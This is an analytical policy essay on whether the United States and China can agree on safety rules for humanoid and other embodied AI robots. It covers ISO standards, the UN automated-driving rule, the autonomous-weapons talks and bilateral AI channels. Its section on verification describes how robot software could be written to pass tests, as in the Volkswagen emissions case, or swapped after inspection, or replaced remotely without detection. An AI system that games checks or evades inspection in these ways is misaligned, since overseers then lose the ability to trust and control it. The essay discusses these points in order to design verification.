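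| Agreement or body | Status in December 2026 | Binding | Does it cover embodied AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO robotics committee | Drafting a safety standard for balancing robots and work on humanoid data | No | Yes, including humanoids |
| UN rule on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Yes, where countries apply it | Driverless road vehicles only |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Drafting in 2027 and 2028 | Undecided | Any machine that picks and attacks targets by itself |
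| US–China AI dialogue | Agreed in 2026, with a channel for incidents | No | No public mention |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed in July 2026 | Founding agreement only | No mention in its stated aims |

### Standards without a veto

ISO lists 33 countries as participants in its robotics committee and another ten as observers. One of the committee's groups is writing the safety standard for robots that have to balance, and another deals with training data for humanoids. According to *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data* (2026), from the government of Shanghai's Pudong district, China leads the data work, which involves 58 experts from 12 countries and regions, including the United States, Britain and Germany. The group probably still has to write most of the standard, although the district describes this as the launch of a global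 standard.

ISO's voting rules help these groups finish their work. A draft standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only the 33 participating members voted, nine would have to vote against a draft to block it. The United States or China can delay a standard with technical objections, but neither can stop it alone.

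The stakes are also lower than in a treaty, because the standards are voluntary and the committee's work excludes military robots. Even so, progress is slow. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers balancing robots, was still a committee draft in mid-2026 and had yet to go to a wider vote.

China's robot policy both helps and complicates work on international safety standards. It funds experts and gives them a reason to take part, since companies and officials want to reduce the technical fragmentation described in *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (Guo, 2026). But China is writing national standards on its own schedule. World Trade Organization rules require members to base compulsory product rules on international standards where these exist or are nearly finished. If China completes its mandatory humanoid standards before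 ISO finishes, it will have less international guidance to base them on, and makers may have to design for two sets of requirements.

Cheung (2025), in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, examined the 65 members of the committee that writes China's standards for humanoid robots. They include an institute belonging to a defence electronics group, several universities that do military research, and companies under American restrictions, such as Huawei and SenseTime. He expects the standards to suit the police and the army, and he expects compulsory Chinese encryption to make the robots hard to combine with foreign systems.

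A committee's membership list shows who can influence a standard but not what it will require. China's first six national standards for humanoids cover ordinary engineering matters. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports in *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* that one of the committee's officials also handles international coordination for a separate working group on embodied intelligence.

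Trade restrictions have disrupted standards work before. After Washington restricted dealings with Huawei in May 2019, American companies were unsure whether their engineers could legally discuss technical details with Huawei's in standards meetings. Some held back, so for about a year the restrictions mostly weakened American influence over standards. The U.S. Commerce Department made an exception for standards work in June 2020 and widened it in 2022.

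### One rule for driverless vehicles, under two treaties

The best precedent for a shared safety rule comes from driverless cars, which are one kind of embodied AI. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rule for vehicles that drive themselves. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives its main terms:

- The maker must run an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life.
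- It must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible.
- The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.
- It must record safety-relevant data.
- The maker must monitor how its vehicles perform after deployment and report the results.

CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that countries adopted the same requirements for self-driving cars in two votes, under two treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada, which do not belong to it, were among 13 countries that voted for the requirements under a 1998 agreement, whose members do not have to accept each other's approvals. A country that votes for a rule under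 the 1998 agreement must start its own process for adopting it, but can still reject the rule.

This arrangement let countries with two very different systems support one text. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while Chinese carmakers need official approval. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, notes that the 1998 version allows both.

UN News expected the rule to enter into force in about a month, but the secretary of the working party behind it told AFP that he expected it to do so in January 2027. The later date fits better with the 1958 agreement, which gives its members six months to object to a new regulation.

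Both governments welcomed the draft in January. The American delegate said her country was proud of the work and would publish the text for public comment, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The Chinese delegate said China was preparing a more detailed national version. The Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that by June China had finished that version as a mandatory standard and was putting it through approval. MIIT, the ministry that organised China's contribution, also runs the campaign to put humanoids to work. A ministry can evidently promote a product and also help write international safety rules for it.

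The vote is also evidence that a trade dispute need not prevent a common rule. In January 2025 the United States had issued a rule barring Chinese software from new connected cars starting with model year 2027, and certain Chinese hardware starting with model year 2030. Both countries could still vote for the UN text because it doesn't oblige either to admit the other's cars, and both did.

They also did not wait for driverless cars to become common. The two countries together had about 8,000 private robotaxis at the end of 2025, according to CTV News, citing the International Energy Agency. Chinese makers shipped more humanoids than that in the same year.

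The driverless-car rule would still be hard to copy for humanoids. Work on it began in 2015 in a forum that had regulated vehicles for decades, and governments have no equivalent forum for robots. The rule's benchmark is a competent driver, and countries already test drivers for a licence. There is no agreed test for a competent shelf stacker or care assistant, let alone for a machine that is supposed to do both jobs. Stopping safely is also harder for a humanoid in difficulty, because it has to get down first, whereas a car can usually pull over.

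Delivery robots are a more likely next step. The expert groups that checked the UN's existing vehicle regulations concluded that these robots might eventually need their own category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*. The group that drafted the driving rule has asked for three more years, and its topics include system updates and mutual recognition (GlobalAutoRegs).

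### Two more years on autonomous weapons

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

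Swiss officials, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists told the Associated Press that it was a delay and blamed Russia above all. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have to produce a text, but any single member can still reject it.

The UN defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. This definition depends on what a machine does rather than on its shape, so it would cover an armed humanoid that chose its own targets. It would not cover the same robot under remote control, or one that only carried ammunition. China has used a much narrower definition. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them as weapons that, among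 other things, nobody could stop once they had started, so the ban would not cover a robot with a working stop button.

The main objection comes from military powers that want to keep their freedom to develop these weapons, so industrial robot policy is probably not the main reason for the deadlock. The weapons are mostly drones and missiles, Russia is not a major robot maker, and countries have discussed the issue for more than ten years, since well before the humanoid boom.

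Countries could write a treaty outside the consensus system. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts both countries that support a binding instrument and those that are open to one. Countries that wanted to ban landmines left the same convention's talks and wrote their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out many of the most important developers.

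### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Their officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

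Nobody has explained publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the notifications each side would give are also unclear. The public accounts are about advanced AI models and don't mention robots, but a robot incident would fit the purpose well because a security flaw that spreads from robot to robot, like the one in Unitree's machines, could affect owners in several countries within hours.

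In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before their release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is the American account of a spoken understanding. The word "major" would also allow a great deal, since few people would call sending an armed robot into one building a major military action.

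The two governments made these agreements while their disputes continued. Washington tightened controls on AI chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the unresolved issues. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

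Meanwhile, China's preferred forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, has moved from a proposal to a signed agreement. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding document on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also reports the signing. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

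Xinhua names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, none of which is a leading robot maker. A body made up mostly of potential customers could help spread Chinese robot standards, but it is poorly suited to settling differences with American, Japanese or German makers.

### How promotion can get in the way

The argument that state promotion of robotics makes international safety agreements harder to reach has three parts. Once jobs, exports and national prestige depend on moving fast, a government will resist rules that slow its companies. If armies can use civilian robots, governments will also weigh the military effects of any limit on them. And each trade barrier reduces the trust that an agreement needs.

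Trump has given the first argument some direct support. The Straits Times reports that when he agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. China's June campaign adds to the pressure, because local officials have to report results within months and an international rule would take years.

Statements from both sides show the loss of trust. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told executives that he didn't want subsidised robots "attacking us in America". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst, replied in the Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026) that Washington was stretching the idea of national security to justify trade barriers. The American import proclamation of October is unlikely to have changed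 his mind.

Those who still expect agreement reply that exporters need common rules, that an accident harms every maker, and that both states want to keep control of the machines. The first argument is strong for Chinese makers, which have spare capacity and need foreign buyers to fill it. Separate tests in every market would cost a small maker a far larger share of its sales than they would cost Unitree or Agibot.

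American import rules reduce this benefit without removing it. A Chinese maker gains little in the United States from meeting a common safety rule if it can't get a new model authorised there. It could still use the same tests in Europe or South-East Asia. Vietnam, Mexico and Thailand are the fastest-growing destinations for China's exports of industrial robots, according to a People's Daily report cited by the Global Times.

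A bad accident doesn't always harm every maker, and can help a rival if customers can tell the companies apart. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding. Customers probably can't tell humanoid makers apart yet, so an early disaster might well hurt the whole industry.

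Both states want control mainly over machines on their own territory. This gives them a reason to write similar domestic rules but much less reason to accept limits that the other side can check.

Rivalry makes countries more likely to agree on rules that make a product easier to sell, and less likely to agree on rules that restrict how many robots they have, how fast they improve them or what their armies do with them. The votes on driverless vehicles and the failure in Geneva fit this pattern, although two cases can't prove it.

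### Commercial robots in military hands

Small drones are the clearest case of commercial machines being used in war. Russia and Ukraine both used large numbers of Chinese consumer drones in Ukraine. DJI, the main maker, suspended its business in both countries in April 2022, but resellers kept supplying the drones.

Four-legged robots have followed on a much smaller scale. In 2023 American marines tested a rocket launcher on a robot dog that defence journalists identified as a Unitree Go1. In May 2024 the Chinese army showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise in Cambodia. The machine looked like one of Unitree's, but the company said it did not sell to the military. Ukrainian soldiers have tested robot dogs for scouting trenches.

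In 2022, Unitree joined Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and three other companies in publicly promising not to arm their general-purpose robots. A manufacturer can keep that promise and its robots can still end up armed, because it doesn't control resellers or the armies that buy from them.

These examples show that civilian and military robots do overlap, but the examples are mostly trials and displays. Humanoids are still a poor choice for most combat because they are slow, fall over and need frequent charging. Carrying supplies or entering damaged buildings would be more plausible uses. Cheung argues that emergency rescue work in China could be a way to develop such abilities without drawing attention. That is possible, but a robot that clears rubble is also useful after an earthquake, and an inspector couldn't tell by looking at it whether it was meant for rescue or military use.

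An agreement that limits humanoid robots in general would affect every army that hopes to use them. One that limits only armed robots would not affect most of the industry, so manufacturers could accept it more easily, but inspectors would have more trouble checking compliance.

China has shown it can restrict exports when it wants to. From September 2023 it required licences for some powerful civilian drones and their parts. A year later it banned the export of any civilian drone that the exporter knows is for military use.

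In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as well as technology that is already public. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

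If the final list includes models that control robots, the draft might require a licence for a robot sold abroad with a restricted model on its own computer, but not for one that sends its camera images to a server in China and gets instructions back. Makers would then have a reason to keep the model in China, and foreign governments would have more reason to fear remote control and spying. Beijing could use such export controls to carry out an agreement, but imposing them unilaterally may increase the suspicion that makes agreement hard.

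### Counting machines and checking software

A safety rule that delays every robot maker by six months doesn't change which makers are ahead. If only one country obeys it, that country's makers lose half a year of sales to their rivals. Each government therefore wants to know whether the other is complying, and how easily it can check depends heavily on what the rule limits.

Suppose two countries agree that exported humanoids must not accept movement commands from the maker without the owner's consent. An inspection might go like this:

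1. The inspector counts the robots and records their identity codes. This is fairly easy for machines the size of a person, and easier still if each has a code that nobody can alter, as China proposes.
2. The inspector opens a few robots and checks the motors, sensors and radio equipment. A robot without a radio can't receive commands from abroad.
3. The inspector computes a digital fingerprint of the installed software and compares it with the fingerprint of the version that both countries tested. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
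4. The inspector leaves. That night the maker sends an update, and the robots no longer run the software that passed.

The main difficulty with inspections is that a robot maker could restore the approved software in every robot while inspectors waited for visas. The number of inspections is a smaller problem. If 5% of a fleet of 10,000 robots ran forbidden software, checking 59 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

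A special chip in each robot could continuously report the fingerprint and sign each report so that nobody could forge it, but both sides would have to trust the chip. American officials are unlikely to trust one that uses compulsory Chinese encryption, and Chinese officials would have similar doubts about an American design.

Even an accurate fingerprint only identifies the software. It doesn't show what the software will do, because nobody can read a learned model and predict its behaviour in every situation. And if a general language model like the one in the HexaShell experiments controls the robot from a distant server, the model's owner can replace it without changing the software inside the robot, so the fingerprint check will not detect the replacement.

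Software can also be written to pass a test. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly than they did on the road. American researchers found this by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving. The UN's driving rule applies the same idea by requiring data recorders and monitoring after deployment, because it is harder for a company to fake results over months of normal use than during one day in a laboratory.

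Autonomous weapons are the hardest case for safety agreements. A single software setting may determine whether a robot needs a soldier's approval before firing, and an outside observer couldn't see the difference. An army won't hand over its combat recordings to prove that a person approved each shot, and it could edit them if it did.

Rules about accidents are much easier to check. People who are hurt talk to doctors, lawyers and journalists, and bystanders film robots in public places. A government could hide an accident inside a state-owned factory, but it would struggle to hide repeated accidents among exported robots. Limits built into the hardware, such as low motor power, fall in between, because an inspector can measure them but an owner can later replace the hardware.

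### The agreement most within reach

Technical standards are the most feasible of the three kinds of agreement. ISO will very probably finish its standard for balancing robots, because no country can veto it and manufacturers need something to test against. But the standard will be voluntary and cover only industrial workplaces.

The most feasible binding agreement is a common safety rule for mobile robots, modeled on the 1998 vehicle agreement. Countries would adopt the same tests, data recorders and accident reports. Each would enforce them at home, so the United States and China would not need to trust each other's inspectors. The United States could keep its import restrictions, and China could add its own requirements. A country that enforced the rule badly would mainly endanger its own residents, so it would gain less by cheating than it would under a weapons limit.

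Mutual recognition would help exporters more, but it requires each country to accept the other's approvals. Europe, Japan and South Korea could plausibly accept each other's robot approvals, since they already do so for cars. The United States and China are unlikely to do the same while Washington treats Chinese machines as a security risk.

Delivery robots are the sensible place to start, because they have one task, operate on public pavements and already interest the UN's vehicle experts. But the driving rule took eleven years, so a rule for humanoids before the early 2030s would be quick.

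The United States and China could take a smaller step much sooner by agreeing to use their new incident channel to warn each other when one discovers a flaw that lets outsiders take over robots in the other's territory. This would not slow any company down, and the country receiving the warning could check the flaw for itself.

An accident serious enough to frighten buyers away from every brand could improve the chances of a wider rule. China could also improve them by basing its mandatory humanoid standards on ISO's text, which would show foreign makers that one design could satisfy both. The chances would fall if someone discovered a deliberately hidden control in an exported robot, or if armed humanoids were used regularly in a war.
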